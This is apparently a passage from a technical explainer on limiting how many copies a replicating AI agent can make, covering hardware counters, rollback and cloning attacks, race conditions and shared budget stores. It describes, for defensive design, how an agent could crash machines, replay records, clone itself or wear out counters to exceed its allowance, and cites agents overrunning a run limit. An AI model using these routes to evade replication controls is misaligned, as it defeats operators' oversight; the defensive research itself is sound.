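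If the program saves the new file and crashes before advancing the hardware counter, the disk holds both "3 left" with number 7 and "2 left" with number 8, while the hardware still reads 7. A program that requires an exact match will load "3 left". This does no harm if the copy has not started, but if the gate has already let the copy run, it goes uncounted.

A less strict program might also accept a file whose counter value is one ahead of the hardware counter, so that it could finish the interrupted update. The program would then accept two states, and the agent could choose between them.

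An agent that can crash the machine on purpose can create two different files with the same number. It loads file 7, asks for a copy on machine A, and cuts the power after the program saves a file numbered 8. It then loads file 7 again, asks for a copy on machine B, and cuts the power at the same point. The disk now holds two files numbered 8, and each will match once the counter reaches 8.

The program can prevent uncounted copies by giving its approval only after it has saved the file and raised the counter. An honest agent can still be locked out, a problem that Memoir aims to solve.

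### Replaying only the same request

Parno and colleagues replaced the version number with a summary of everything the program has ever been asked to do. The summary is a hash chain:

- *h*₀ = 0
- *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th request, *H* is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Memoir keeps the latest hash in the TPM's protected memory, so a chain missing its newest entries doesn't match that hash.

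Suppose the agent's state is "3 left" with summary *h*₇, and request *r*₈ asks for a copy on machine A. Memoir proceeds as follows:

1. Software outside the TEE saves the current state and *r*₈ to disk.
2. The protected program checks that the state's summary matches the one in the TPM, computes *h*₈ = *H*(*h*₇ ‖ *r*₈) and writes *h*₈ to the TPM.
3. The program carries out the request and returns its answer and the new sealed state, "2 left".
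4. The outside software saves the new state, then passes on the answer.

If the machine crashes after step 2, the TPM contains *h*₈ but the disk only has the state for *h*₇. With a plain counter, the program would be unable to continue. In Memoir, the outside software presents the old state together with *r*₈. The program computes *H*(*h*₇ ‖ *r*₈), finds that it equals the hash in the TPM, and carries out *r*₈ again. If the agent tries to substitute a request for machine B, the hash does not match and the program rejects the request.

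This is safe only if the program gives the same answer both times, so Memoir requires it to be deterministic. Random numbers come from a generator whose starting value is part of the sealed state, so the program draws the same numbers after a crash. A payment program under Memoir would therefore reuse its old reference number, unlike the restored agent in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. A language model agent's answers are harder to repeat exactly, but only the small program that counts copies would have to be deterministic.

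The agent may receive the same approval several times by crashing repeatedly. If *r*₈ contains the gate's nonce, the duplicates are worthless.

Memoir updates the TPM before it carries out the request because an answer can leak even if it is withheld. Parno and colleagues describe a password checker that takes longer when the password is wrong. An attacker could submit a guess, wait, and crash the machine if no answer arrived in time. If the program had not yet updated the TPM, the failed guess would leave no trace. Partly for the same reason, they rejected a two-phase design, in which the program prepares a result and commits to it later. A leak from a copy counter would reveal less, since the agent can usually predict the answer.

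Their threat model excludes denial of service, so someone who deletes the saved state can permanently disable the program. This failure is safe for a limit on copying, because an agent that destroys its own counter record has no allowance left. They also assume that nobody physically reads the processor's memory. Under these assumptions, they wrote a machine-checked proof of the design's safety, with 74 named theorems and 5,816 steps.

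### Skipping a number after a crash

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) deals with files that an attacker can prepare by crashing the machine at chosen moments. According to Burke and colleagues, its recovery method always raises the hardware counter by two.

In the example with two files numbered 8, the hardware counter still reads 7. If recovery raised the counter to 8, one of the leftover files could pass as current. Ariadne's recovery instead moves the counter to 9, and the recovered state must also be numbered 9. Both files numbered 8 are then useless, because the counter will never read 8 again. According to Burke and colleagues, Strackx and Piessens proved that advancing the counter by two is necessary to stop such attacks.

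The method costs one extra increment per crash, which matters only if increments are expensive. For some hardware they are.

### How slow are hardware counters, and how soon do they wear out?

Each increment writes to memory that survives a power cut. Such memory is slow, and its cells tolerate a limited number of writes. *CRISP* collects figures for several kinds of hardware, taking those for SGX from ROTE, a system published in 2017 that spreads a counter over several servers:

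| Counter | Time to raise it | Time to read it | Increments before it fails or runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter service | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | about 1.05 million |
| TPM | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| RPMB in eMMC flash | about 20 ms | about 4 ms | 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion |

Other measurements of the SGX service fall in or near this range. In *SPEICHER*, Bailleu, Thalheim and colleagues measured about 250 ms per increment. Brandenburger and colleagues measured an average of 60 ms on Windows and cite another team's figure of about 95 ms.

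TPM counter speeds vary more. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives about ten increments a second, or 100 ms each. The specification that Parno and colleagues worked from required a chip to sustain only one increment every five seconds. They used the TPM's general-purpose protected memory instead of its counters. Each write to that memory took 34–82 ms, and it would last for only about 100,000 writes.

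These limits severely restrict a database. At 250 ms per increment, a program can save at most four updates a second, and 1.05 million increments take about three days. At 80 ms, they take less than one day. Bailleu and colleagues likewise expected a busy storage system to wear out an SGX counter within a couple of days.

They avoided the problem by raising the hardware counter after the database has written a batch of changes to disk. This allowed 70,000 counter updates a second, but each update remains provisional until the hardware counter is raised, and a rollback before then could go unnoticed. A gate that used such a counter would have to wait for the hardware before releasing a copy, so it would gain little from the extra speed.

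Parno and colleagues also reduce writes with a faster version of Memoir, which keeps recent history in a TPM register. Software can change this register only by hashing in more data, and it resets to zero when the machine restarts. A special routine therefore copies the result to the slow memory before each shutdown. This takes two slow writes each time the machine starts, and they estimate that a TPM would last more than 136 years. The machine needs a backup power supply to run the routine during a power cut. If somebody disconnects the supply and the routine doesn't run, a marker in the slow memory reveals this and Memoir refuses to run. This version is therefore faster but gives less protection against lock-out.

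### What became of Intel's counters

Intel's service relied on a small separate engine with its own firmware, a battery-powered clock and storage protected against replay. A special enclave kept a database of all the counters and used the engine's storage to detect old versions of that database. Application enclaves could create, read, raise or delete a counter through this special enclave.

Intel intended the service partly for limits much like a copy budget. Cen and Zhang mention media licences that allow a film to play a fixed number of times, and Intel supplied sample code that enforces a maximum number of uses.

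The service could also lose every existing counter, because the special enclave started a new database if it detected that the old one was corrupt or if it lost its pairing with the engine. Cen and Zhang tell programmers to expect this and handle the error. A replication gate would have to refuse replication when the counter is missing. If it instead created a new counter and accepted whatever record the agent had, an agent that damaged the database would get its old allowance back.

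Intel has since withdrawn the service from most platforms. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support article last reviewed in August 2021, says that Intel removed it from all Linux systems starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit, but that Windows 10 still had the counters. A member of Intel's support staff contradicted the article on Windows, writing in a forum thread started by Jangid__Mohit_Kumar that Intel no longer supported the service on any platform.

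Servers generally lack the engine that the service depends on. The support employee said servers were the biggest market for SGX, and agreed that the decision was commercial, not a response to security concerns.

Burke and colleagues note that newer TEEs that protect whole virtual machines, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, have no trusted counters either. A designer who uses these TEEs has to add a TPM, a hardware security module or a counter service on other machines.

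Wilde and colleagues provide counters in the security monitor's firmware instead. An enclave can have the monitor create a counter, which only enclaves with the same software identifier can read or raise. The counter is tied to that identifier rather than to a program version, so an update does not reset it. When the enclave loads its saved state, it compares the number in the file with the monitor's and treats any mismatch as a rollback.

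Keyfort's rollback protection adds about 160 lines of code and less than 1.5% to running time. Keyfort stores its record of software versions in replay-protected flash so that the record survives a restart. The counters must also survive a restart, because a counter that started again from zero could match an old file.

### One increment per copy

A replicating agent would use these counters far less often than a database does, because each copy requires transferring a model's weights and starting a program on another machine, which can take minutes. Even the slowest SGX counter would add only a quarter of a second. A TPM limited to one increment every five seconds would still be fast enough for an agent that makes a copy every ten minutes.

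Wear is not much of a problem at this rate either:

| Memory that records each copy | Writes it tolerates | Lifetime at one copy every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | 1.05 million | about 20 years |
| TPM counter, low estimate | 300,000 | about 5.7 years |
| TPM general-purpose memory | 100,000 | about 1.9 years |

The designer must make sure the counter rises only when the agent makes a copy. If the counter also protected the agent's working memory, it would have to rise each time the agent saved a checkpoint, and the system would face the same limits as databases. A copy limit does not require protecting working memory, because an agent that restores its old plans and conversations gains no extra copying allowance as long as the counter record stays current.

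A counter shared by many agents would wear out faster. If 1,000 agents each make a copy every ten minutes and one SGX counter records every copy, the counter has to rise 1.7 times a second. It could keep up even at 250 ms per increment, but it would reach 1.05 million increments in about a week. Software can reduce the number of hardware counters but not the number of writes. In Memoir, for example, a management program keeps a table with one entry for each protected program and uses the TPM only to protect the table.

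An agent might also wear out a counter deliberately. An SGX counter lasts between one and three days if the agent can raise it as fast as the hardware allows. The agent gains a great deal if the gate's operator then switches off the check. If the gate instead refuses every copy after the counter fails, the attack doesn't benefit the agent, although it may harm others that share the hardware.

Because copies are rare and each one counts the same, a designer can also use a signed record that doesn't change with each copy. Suppose the hardware counter reads 7 and the issuer signs "copies allowed until the counter reads 10". The gate raises the counter by one before each copy and refuses once it reads 10. The signed record stays the same throughout, so the agent has no older version to replay. A crash can waste one copy but cannot lock the agent out of the rest. The issuer can grant more copies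 by signing a higher limit, or withdraw some by raising the counter.

This works only while every copy goes through the same counter, and the gate still needs a trustworthy reading. But the counter now holds the only number that changes, which removes both the saved allowance and the crash problem that Memoir and Ariadne were built to solve.

### How to restore a backup without lowering the counter

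Operators sometimes have good reason to return to an earlier state, for instance when an update makes an agent malfunction. A counter check that rejects all old files also rejects the backup the operator wants to restore. The counter is designed so that operators cannot lower it to match the backup, since an intruder with an operator's access could then lower it too.

Burke and colleagues solve this with Rebound, a system in which a restore counts as another step forward. A trusted program called the reference monitor handles every change of state. When an operator asks for an earlier version, the monitor does the following:

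1. It checks that the earlier version is in its history and that nobody has barred it from use.
2. It checks that the operator's policy allows the restore.
3. It creates a new version with the old contents and records where they came from.
4. It raises the hardware counter and seals the new version under the new value.

Suppose an agent's program is at version 8, and version 7 was the last one that worked. Restoring it through the monitor saves the contents of version 7 as version 9, and the hardware counter then reads 9. If an attacker puts back the original file without going through the monitor, the file still fails the comparison because it is numbered 7.

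The monitor's history needs the same protection as the current state. Burke and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves the current files alone and supplies an old list of available backups, so that the operator picks a version that has since been withdrawn. Rebound therefore combines the hashes of the version history, the list of backups and the audit log into one digest and seals it with the counter. To withdraw a version, the monitor adds a permanent mark to the history instead of deleting the entry, so nobody can revive the version by hiding the deletion.

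The most useful feature for a replicating agent is that an operator can restore selected items, such as last week's program and memory, and leave the counter record at "2 left". If the operator also restored the counter record, the agent would receive a properly sealed "3 left" with a current number, which would pass the comparison. The designer could prevent this by having the monitor withdraw each counter record as soon as the next one exists.

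Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software deployment in GitLab, a platform for building and releasing programs. Updates and restores added less than one second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones. With 100 earlier releases in the history, an operation took 0.5 to 1 second per item. This delay would matter little for an agent that an operator restores only occasionally.

Rebound enforces whatever policy it is given, and Burke and colleagues treat choosing that policy as a separate problem. They also consider an administrator who misuses legitimate access. Rebound lets the administrator perform any restore the policy permits and records who did it in a log that nobody can edit undetected. If the policy permits restoring counter records, an administrator can repeatedly restore an agent's old allowance, and auditors will find out only when they read the log.

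## Why does a counter that stops rollback not stop simultaneous copies?

A monotonic counter exposes old records, but two copies of an agent can both hold the current record. Both match the counter, so both pass the check. Running two or more copies from the same state at the same time is called cloning. It is an attack on a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but it is normal operation for a replicating agent, because a new copy usually starts with its parent's files.

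### Rollback and cloning

In the rollback example by Wilde and colleagues, an attacker restarts a program from its earlier state *s*₀. In a cloning attack, the attacker starts a second instance from *s*₀ while the first is still running, then sends input *i*₁ to one and *i*₂ to the other. If *s*₀ is "1 left" and each input asks for a copy, each instance approves one, although neither has loaded an outdated file.

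A program that saves nothing has no old state to return to, but its owner can still clone it. If its output is partly random, the owner can run many instances and keep the result they like best. Wilde and colleagues found a similar weakness in Ten, a blockchain platform with rollback protection. An operator could start many instances of a program to improve its chance of being chosen to propose the next batch of transactions.

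TEEs prevent some kinds of cloning. In Intel's SGX, nobody can copy a running program's protected memory into a second instance, and one machine cannot open state that another machine sealed. But *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX does not limit how many instances somebody can start on one machine from the same program and saved file. An agent that runs as an ordinary program has neither protection, because whoever controls its machine can copy its memory and files anywhere.

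### Two requests for the last copy

Suppose the counter reads 9, and agents A and B both hold the record "1 left" with the number 9. The gate reads the counter, compares the numbers, and raises the counter once it has approved the copy. If both requests arrive together, the steps can interleave:

| Step | Request from A | Request from B | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads 9, which matches | | 9 |
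| 2 | | The gate reads 9, which matches | 9 |
| 3 | The gate approves and raises the counter | | 10 |
| 4 | | The gate approves and raises the counter | 11 |

The agents have made two copies from an allowance of one. If 50 agents get their requests in before step 3, they make 50 copies. Programmers call this a race condition. Slow hardware makes it easier to exploit, because if the counter takes 250 ms to raise, other requests have that long to pass the check.

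Simultaneous copies can get past both a nonce and the second reading that the remote gate in the previous section required before it released a copy. Suppose two gates receive "3 left" with the number 7 at the same time. Both get a signed reading of 7, and the nonce does not help because both readings are genuine and recent. The issuer signs a "2 left" record with the number 8 for each gate, and the agent then raises the counter once. Both gates request their second reading, receive 8 and let their copies run, so one increment allows two copies to run.

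The remedy is to compare and update in one indivisible step. The gate sends a single command to raise the counter from 9 to 10 only if it currently reads 9. The counter service handles such commands one at a time. A's command succeeds, and B's then fails because the counter is already at 10, so the gate refuses the second copy. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a general version of this rule for agents that share data. If every proposed change lists the versions of everything it relied on, and the system checks those versions and writes the change in one indivisible step, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns.

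Some counters offer only separate commands to read and to raise. They can still enforce the fixed limit from the previous section, "copies allowed until the counter reads 10", if the gate raises the counter first and approves only when the reading afterwards is at most 10. With the counter at 9, A's and B's requests might both raise it before either reads it. Both then read 11 and the gate refuses both, which wastes the last copy but allows no extra one. If the gate reads first and raises afterwards, both requests can read 9 and be approved, which allows one copy too many.

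### The same race between AI agents

Khan (2026) reproduced this race in *Token Budgets* with three AI sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units. Each agent made one call to a language model. The program estimated each call at 31 units in advance, and the actual cost was 23. It checked the budget before each call but recorded the cost only afterwards, so all three agents passed the check while the recorded spending was still zero. Together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials.

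In another version, the program checked the budget and reserved 31 units in one step, using a lock that admitted one agent at a time. The first reservation left 29 units, too few for another call, so the program refused the other two agents. It stayed within the budget in all 30 trials.

The setup was almost deterministic, so the trials show the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice. Khan wrote the faulty program to imitate a pattern from 11 entries in a catalogue of public problem reports. The same program would have stayed within a budget of 69 or more, because three calls use only 69, so a designer could test such a gate and miss the fault.

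Khan also built a version in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that duplicates a budget or uses it again after handing it over. This prevents mistakes inside one program, but it cannot stop an agent from copying the whole program, budget included, to a second machine.

Heng tested whether showing agents the current total is enough to keep them within a limit. A team of three agents was allowed 20 command runs for a task and exceeded that limit in all five trials. When the agents could see the live count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. They never exceeded it when the software around them kept the count and refused the 21st run. Five trials per version is a small sample, but it shows that agents can exceed a limit even when they see an accurate, current count, if nothing enforces the limit.

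### Seventy-two programs, fourteen open to cloning

Programmers who protect their software against rollback may still overlook cloning. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications from two curated lists, leaving out libraries, frameworks, attacks and projects without documentation. For each remaining application, they read the published design and assessed whether an attacker could gain anything meaningful by rolling it back or cloning it. They did not count attacks that only make a program unavailable.

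Fourteen of the 72 applications, or 19%, were open to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against either attack. The other three used a monotonic counter that stopped rollback but not cloning. Seven of the 14 saved no state at all, so rollback did not apply to them. The vulnerable applications fall into three categories:

| Category | Vulnerable applications | What the attacker does | Result |
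|---|---|---|---|
| A: databases that keep essential data only in working memory | 5 | Connects clients to different instances | One client never sees another's updates |
| B: programs that save their state for restarts | 7 | Runs several instances from the same saved state | Several conflicting states all count as valid |
| C: privacy services that mix requests from many users | 2 | Gives each user a separate instance | The operator can tell who sent which request |

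All three applications with counters are in category B, which is also the closest to a replicating agent with a saved record. One of them, BI-SGX, lets researchers run computations on private data. Another team had proposed labelling each stored item with a new counter value, so that no two items could have the same label. Briongos and colleagues describe how cloning defeats this, here with a counter that starts at 7:

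1. The attacker starts two instances and gives each a different item to store.
2. The first instance raises the counter to 8. The attacker pauses it before it can read the result.
3. The second instance raises the counter to 9.
4. The attacker lets both continue. Both read 9 and label their items with 9.

The database now has two valid items with the same label, even though nobody has lowered the counter, and the attacker can choose which one a researcher receives. If the labels were version numbers on counter records, two different records would both count as the latest. A command that raised the counter and returned the new value in one step would have given the instances different values, 8 and 9.

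Proof of Luck, a method for agreeing on the next block of a blockchain, selects the block using random numbers drawn inside TEEs, so an operator with many instances would have more chances to win. To prevent cloning on the same machine, the program reserves every monotonic counter when it starts, which leaves none for a second instance and stops it from starting. No other application on the machine can use a counter either, and an operator with ten machines can still run ten instances.

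The same team had earlier built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave check for clones of itself. The enclave fills part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, with its own data and tests whether another instance displaces it. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a scale that penalises both missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it cannot detect a copy on another machine, because that copy uses a different cache.

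The survey assessed designs and did not attack all 72 programs, and its lists are not a random sample of SGX software. It also assumes that the attacker controls the machine and the program is honest, but a replicating agent may itself gain from the clones.

### A new machine with a new counter

Hardware counters cause another problem when an agent moves, because the counter stays behind. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, studied how to move SGX programs between cloud servers. Earlier methods transferred a program's working memory but not its counters, and Alder and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this. Applied to a program that keeps an agent's copy allowance, their rollback attack works as follows:

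1. On machine 1, the program creates a counter and raises it to 1. It saves "3 left" as version 1, and the attacker keeps a duplicate.
2. The program approves three copies. Its latest file is now "0 left", version 4, and the counter reads 4.
3. The attacker moves the program to machine 2.
4. The program saves its state there. It has no counter on this machine, so it creates a new one and raises it to 1.
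5. The attacker restarts the program with the duplicate from step 1. Version 1 matches the new counter, and the program accepts "3 left".

The attack works only if machine 2 can open files that the program saved on machine 1. SGX's own sealing keys prevent this, but a program designed to move between machines might get its key from a cloud service instead.

In a related attack, the attacker moves the program to machine 2 immediately after the first save, and it continues running there. The attacker also restarts the version 1 file on machine 1, where the counter still reads 1. Two instances now run at once, and each matches the counter on its own machine.

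Alder and colleagues conclude that a safe move must disable the old counter and recreate it on the new machine with the same value. Their software deletes the old counter and waits for confirmation before it sends the value. Raising the new counter to that value step by step would be slow, so the software on the new machine stores the old value and adds it to a counter that starts at 0.

A replicating agent cannot follow the first of these rules, because the parent keeps running after the copy starts. If the child received its own counter with the same value, parent and child would each have a valid "2 left" and could make four more copies between them without either presenting an old record.

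If the record named its counter, as the previous section suggested, step 5 would fail because machine 2's counter has a different identifier. But a legitimate copy on machine 2 would then need a new record from the issuer, and the issuer would have to deduct the child's allowance from the parent's.

### How many agents does a hop limit allow?

Limits that each agent carries separately can permit a very large population even if nobody replays a record or exploits a race. With a hop limit of 3 and *b* copies per agent, the total is 1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³, including the first agent:

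| Copies per agent (*b*) | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Agents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,101 |

A designer who wants at most 100 agents could add a cap of four copies per agent, which allows 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. But this cap also prevents the first agent from making 50 direct copies, even though that would bring the population to only 51.

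The population can also grow quickly if every child inherits the copy budget, even when every agent follows the rules. If an agent with *n* copies left makes a copy and both then have *n* − 1 left, the population can reach 2^*n*. A budget of 3 allows eight agents, which is seven copies instead of three, and a budget of 10 allows 1,024 agents.

The total number of copies allowed stays fixed if the parent and child divide the remaining allowance. An agent with 10 copies left could make one, give it an allowance of 4 and keep 5. The lineage has then made one copy and may make nine more, and further divisions leave the total at 10. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies the same principle to resources such as computing time and requires that all agents together use no more than the system's budget.

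*Concordat* (2026), a software library for AI agents, divides budgets in this way. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could give a child −5 and increase its own allowance by 5. A later version fixed this.

In *Concordat*, the software that runs the agents keeps track of how the replication count is divided among them. If the agents carried their shares as signed records, a parent could save a record saying "10 left" before a division and present it afterwards, so something other than the agents has to keep track of each division.

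To limit the total number of copies, every copy in the lineage must draw on one shared budget, and each deduction must be indivisible. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, add that lost replies, repeated messages and network failures can also cause overspending. Their design reserves part of the budget for a specific operation before an agent starts it.

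### Finding the extra copy afterwards

Gates could approve copies independently and look for overspending later, instead of checking a shared budget before every approval. Lightweight Collective Memory, a protocol by Brandenburger and colleagues, helps clients of a program in a TEE detect both rollback and cloning. It needs no hardware counter and still works after the program moves to another machine.

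Each client stores the number and hash of its last operation and sends both with its next request. The program keeps the same information for every client and stops if a request doesn't match its record. Suppose the clients are gates, and gate 1 has just received approval number 12 from one instance of a counting program. If an attacker directs gate 1's next request to a clone that started from approval 10, the request won't match the clone's record, and the clone will stop.

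If the attacker always keeps the gates on separate instances, each instance can approve the full remaining budget until the gates compare their histories.

The protocol also reports which operations more than half of the clients have seen. With five gates, an attacker might connect three to one instance and two to the other. A majority can then never see new approvals on the smaller side. If every gate waits until a majority has seen an approval before it lets the copy run, the smaller side releases no copies, so the protocol prevents extra copies instead of only detecting them. The wait depends on how often the other gates send requests, but they can shorten it by sending empty ones. The protocol assumes honest clients that trust each other, so the clients could be gates but not replicating agents.

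Electronic cash has the same problem as a signed copy budget, because anyone can duplicate the file that represents a coin. Online systems solve it by asking the bank about every payment. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, designed coins that shops can accept without contacting the bank. Customers stay anonymous unless they spend a coin twice. In simplified form, the scheme works as follows:

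1. The customer prepares many pairs of numbers. The first number in a pair is a random value *a*, and the second is *a* ⊕ *u*, where *u* contains the customer's account number and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ.
2. The bank checks a random half of the pairs. It signs fingerprints of the rest, which form the coin, without seeing them.
3. To accept the coin, a shop sends one random bit for each pair. The customer reveals *a* if the bit is 1 and *a* ⊕ *u* if it is 0.
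4. The shop later sends the coin and the answers to the bank.

Neither number in a pair reveals *u* by itself. If the customer spends the coin again, the second shop's random bits will almost certainly differ from the first shop's in at least one place. The bank then has both numbers of that pair and can combine them to recover *u*. For example, if *a* is 1011 and *u* is 0110, then *a* ⊕ *u* is 1101, and 1011 ⊕ 1101 gives 0110. With 20 pairs, the chance that the two shops' bits all match is about one in a million.

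A customer and a dishonest second shop could get round this by sending the bank the same answers the first shop received. The bank would know that one shop was lying but not which one, and it could not identify the customer. Chaum and colleagues therefore give each shop its own fixed string of bits, which differs from every other shop's in many places.

Gates that compare counter records would not need this cryptography, because agents do not normally need anonymity and their records can name them. But if copies share their parent's key, the comparison shows only that the lineage exceeded its budget, not which copy was responsible.

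### Is detection any use once the copy is running?

Identifying a cheat deters only someone who fears the consequences. In *Secure and Privacy-preserving CBDC Offline Payments using a Secure Element*, Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues expect penalties to discourage individuals who double-spend a central bank's digital money for profit, but not a state that wants to damage trust in the currency. They therefore combine identifying double-spenders afterwards with a secure chip that deletes each digital token after its owner spends it.

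The operator of a replicating agent may risk losing a deposit or an account, or facing legal liability. These penalties may not deter an agent that has escaped its operator's control. Detection still helps the operator if the extra copies were made by accident, for example after restoring a backup.

The possible damage also differs. A bank that finds a double-spent coin knows the amount involved and can try to recover it from the customer. An extra copy of an agent keeps acting, and can make more copies, until somebody stops it. If the number of agents doubles every ten minutes, as in the earlier expiry example, one extra copy can become 64 agents between hourly comparisons of the gates' records, or 4,096 if the comparisons are two hours apart. Both figures assume that the gates accept its records throughout and that there are enough machines.

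After a discovery, the gate's options depend on what it controls. A compute provider can shut down the copies on its own machines, but a service that released the key to a model's weights cannot take the key back from a copy that has already used it. Either kind of gate can refuse further requests from the lineage. Chaum and colleagues proposed a similar measure for digital cash, a blacklist that lets shops refuse a double spender's other coins. If all copies share one key, refusing requests also blocks the copies that stayed within their allowance.

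## Where can the latest value be kept, and who must consult it?

A gate has to check the lineage's remaining budget before it approves a copy, because it may be unable to stop an extra copy discovered afterwards. The budget can be stored as a single number in an ordinary database. This limits copying as long as no agent can restore an earlier value and no copy can start until a gate has checked the number.

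### How to approve one copy

Suppose an agent in lineage L wants to start a copy on a compute provider's machines. The provider is the gate, and an outside store holds a balance of 3 for the lineage. With a nonce and an indivisible deduction, the approval could run as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent sends the gate a signed request that names the lineage, the child and the request itself, say q1. The child's name is the hash of a new public key, and the child will hold the matching private key.
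2. **Nonce.** The gate picks a nonce *N*, saves it with the request and sends both to the store.
3. **Deduction.** The store checks that the agent belongs to L, that q1 is not yet in its log and that the balance is at least 1. It lowers the balance to 2, adds the child to the lineage and logs q1 with its decision. All of this is one indivisible step, and the store continues only when the result is safely on disk.
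4. **Answer.** The store signs "approved" together with q1, the child's name and *N*.
5. **Check.** The gate verifies the signature, compares the request, the child's name and the nonce with the ones it saved, and deletes *N*.
6. **Start.** The gate starts the child named in the answer and no other.

The answer names the child, so nobody can use it to start a different agent, and the nonce makes it valid for only one request at one gate.

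If a grandchild uses a copied key to pose as the first agent, the store still deducts the new copy from the same balance, so the budget holds. A hop limit can fail, though, because the store would record the grandchild's child as generation 1 instead of 3.

An agent could also try to get a new balance by registering as the first agent of another lineage, so the store should let only the issuer open a lineage.

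### Retrying after a lost reply

Networks lose messages and computers crash, so the gate sometimes has to repeat a request without knowing how far the first attempt got. It sends q1 again with a new nonce, and the log tells the store whether it has already deducted the copy:

| What went wrong | Balance before the retry | What happens on the retry |
|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the store | 3 | The store deducts one copy and approves |
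| The answer never reached the gate | 2 | The store finds q1 in its log and signs the same decision with the new nonce |
| The gate crashed before it started the child | 2 | The store repeats its decision, and the gate starts the child |
| The gate crashed just after it started the child | 2 | The gate finds the child already running and does not start another |

If the gate cannot find out whether the child is running, it should assume the child is, because a mistake may then lose the lineage a copy but will never add one.

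Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, use a similar technique to store a value on several machines. Every request has a unique identifier, and the client resends it until enough machines have confirmed. Repeats are harmless there because a machine ignores any write that is no newer than the value it holds. But a repeated deduction would lower the balance again, so the store must remember q1.

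The log stays small because a lineage with a budget of 3 can never have more than three approved requests. An agent restored from a checkpoint might lose its record of q1 and send the request again under a new identifier. The store would then deduct a second copy from the budget, so the agent can waste its budget but cannot exceed it.

### What the signatures still contribute

The agent no longer carries a counter record that changes with every copy. The issuer must still authorise the budget, and can do so by signing a grant such as "lineage L may make 3 copies". The store verifies the grant when it opens the lineage and records the grant's serial number. If somebody presents the same grant again, the store finds the serial number already recorded and adds nothing to the balance.

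Because the store signs its answers, gates can verify them even when they arrive over an untrusted network. Gates can also keep the signed answers as evidence of what the store approved. Suppose the store approves two copies, crashes, and is restored from a backup that still shows a balance of 3. Each gate can send in the signed answers it has kept. The store finds two requests missing from its log, deducts them and continues with a balance of 1. It must refuse all requests until every gate has reported, because a gate that hasn't reported may hold evidence of another copy.

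### One registry, a group of machines or a public ledger

A designer can keep the balance in a single registry, on a group of machines that confirm each change together, or on a public ledger such as a blockchain, which is a log that many independent parties store and extend under common rules.

| Place for the balance | Whom the gates must trust | Delay for each copy | What happens in a failure |
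|---|---|---|---|
| Single registry | Its operator | One network round trip and one write to disk | All copying stops until the registry returns |
| Group of machines | Enough of the machines, and whoever administers them | Until enough machines have confirmed | Copying continues while enough machines can reach each other |
| Public ledger | The ledger's rules, and enough of its participants | Until the network is unlikely to replace the entry | Copying continues if single participants fail, but a gate without a connection cannot approve |

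A single registry is the simplest choice because one database transaction can perform all of step 3, but it needs durable storage. The AI Replication Sandbox keeps its registry in a running program's memory, so a crash erases it.

A group of machines gives better protection if separate organisations run them, because no single administrator can then raise a balance or restore an old one on every machine. A group that must also tolerate false answers from some machines generally has to be larger than one that only has to survive crashes.

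On a public ledger, a smart contract can check the balance and deduct the copy in one transaction. But a gate may receive an outdated version of the ledger. If it reads the ledger through a single computer, that computer can supply a genuine version with the newest entries missing, just as records can be cut off the end of a hash chain. The gate can guard against this by including its nonce in the request and waiting for the nonce to appear in an accepted entry, since no older version of the ledger can contain it. Anyone reading the ledger can also see how often the lineage copies itself, which some operators will dislike.

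A company that issues the budgets and runs all the gates has little reason to use anything more complicated than one well-protected registry. The other two arrangements are more useful when the gates belong to companies that do not trust each other.

### When the store itself returns to an earlier state

Gates can use their signed answers to correct a restored balance only if somebody notices the restore. An attacker who controls the store's disk would try to hide the restore. Several research systems address this problem, but they were built for databases and cloud servers, not for counting agents.

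Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) observe in *ROTE* that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, so their system lets the processors of several SGX machines help protect each other's state. The attacker in their model can also start several instances of a program and decide when each one runs, but can violate the system's integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. This protection is strong against someone who controls one machine or one data centre. It is weaker against an administrator who can reset all the machines at once, so the machines should have different administrators.

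#### How many machines does a group need?

Keshavarzi and colleagues answered this for a register, which is a stored value that clients can read and overwrite. The machines in their model use TEEs, so they follow the protocol while they run. They may crash, however, and may restart with an older version of their saved state. Messages can take any amount of time, and clients may crash but do not cheat. The answer depends on three limits:

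- *k* is the largest number of faulty machines. A machine is faulty if it stops for good, never stops crashing and restarting, or rolls back at least once.
- *r* is the largest number of machines that roll back at least once. It cannot exceed *k*.
- *b* is the largest number of machines that crash and restart at least once but never roll back and eventually stay up.

Suppose that every machine has storage that survives a power cut and that the three limits hold for the entire run. A reliable register is then possible if and only if the number of machines *n* satisfies

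*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

"Reliable" means that the register behaves as if all reads and writes happened one at a time, and that every client that keeps running eventually gets its answer. Some examples:

| Faulty machines (*k*) | Of these, rolled back (*r*) | Harmless restarts (*b*) | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any number | 3 |
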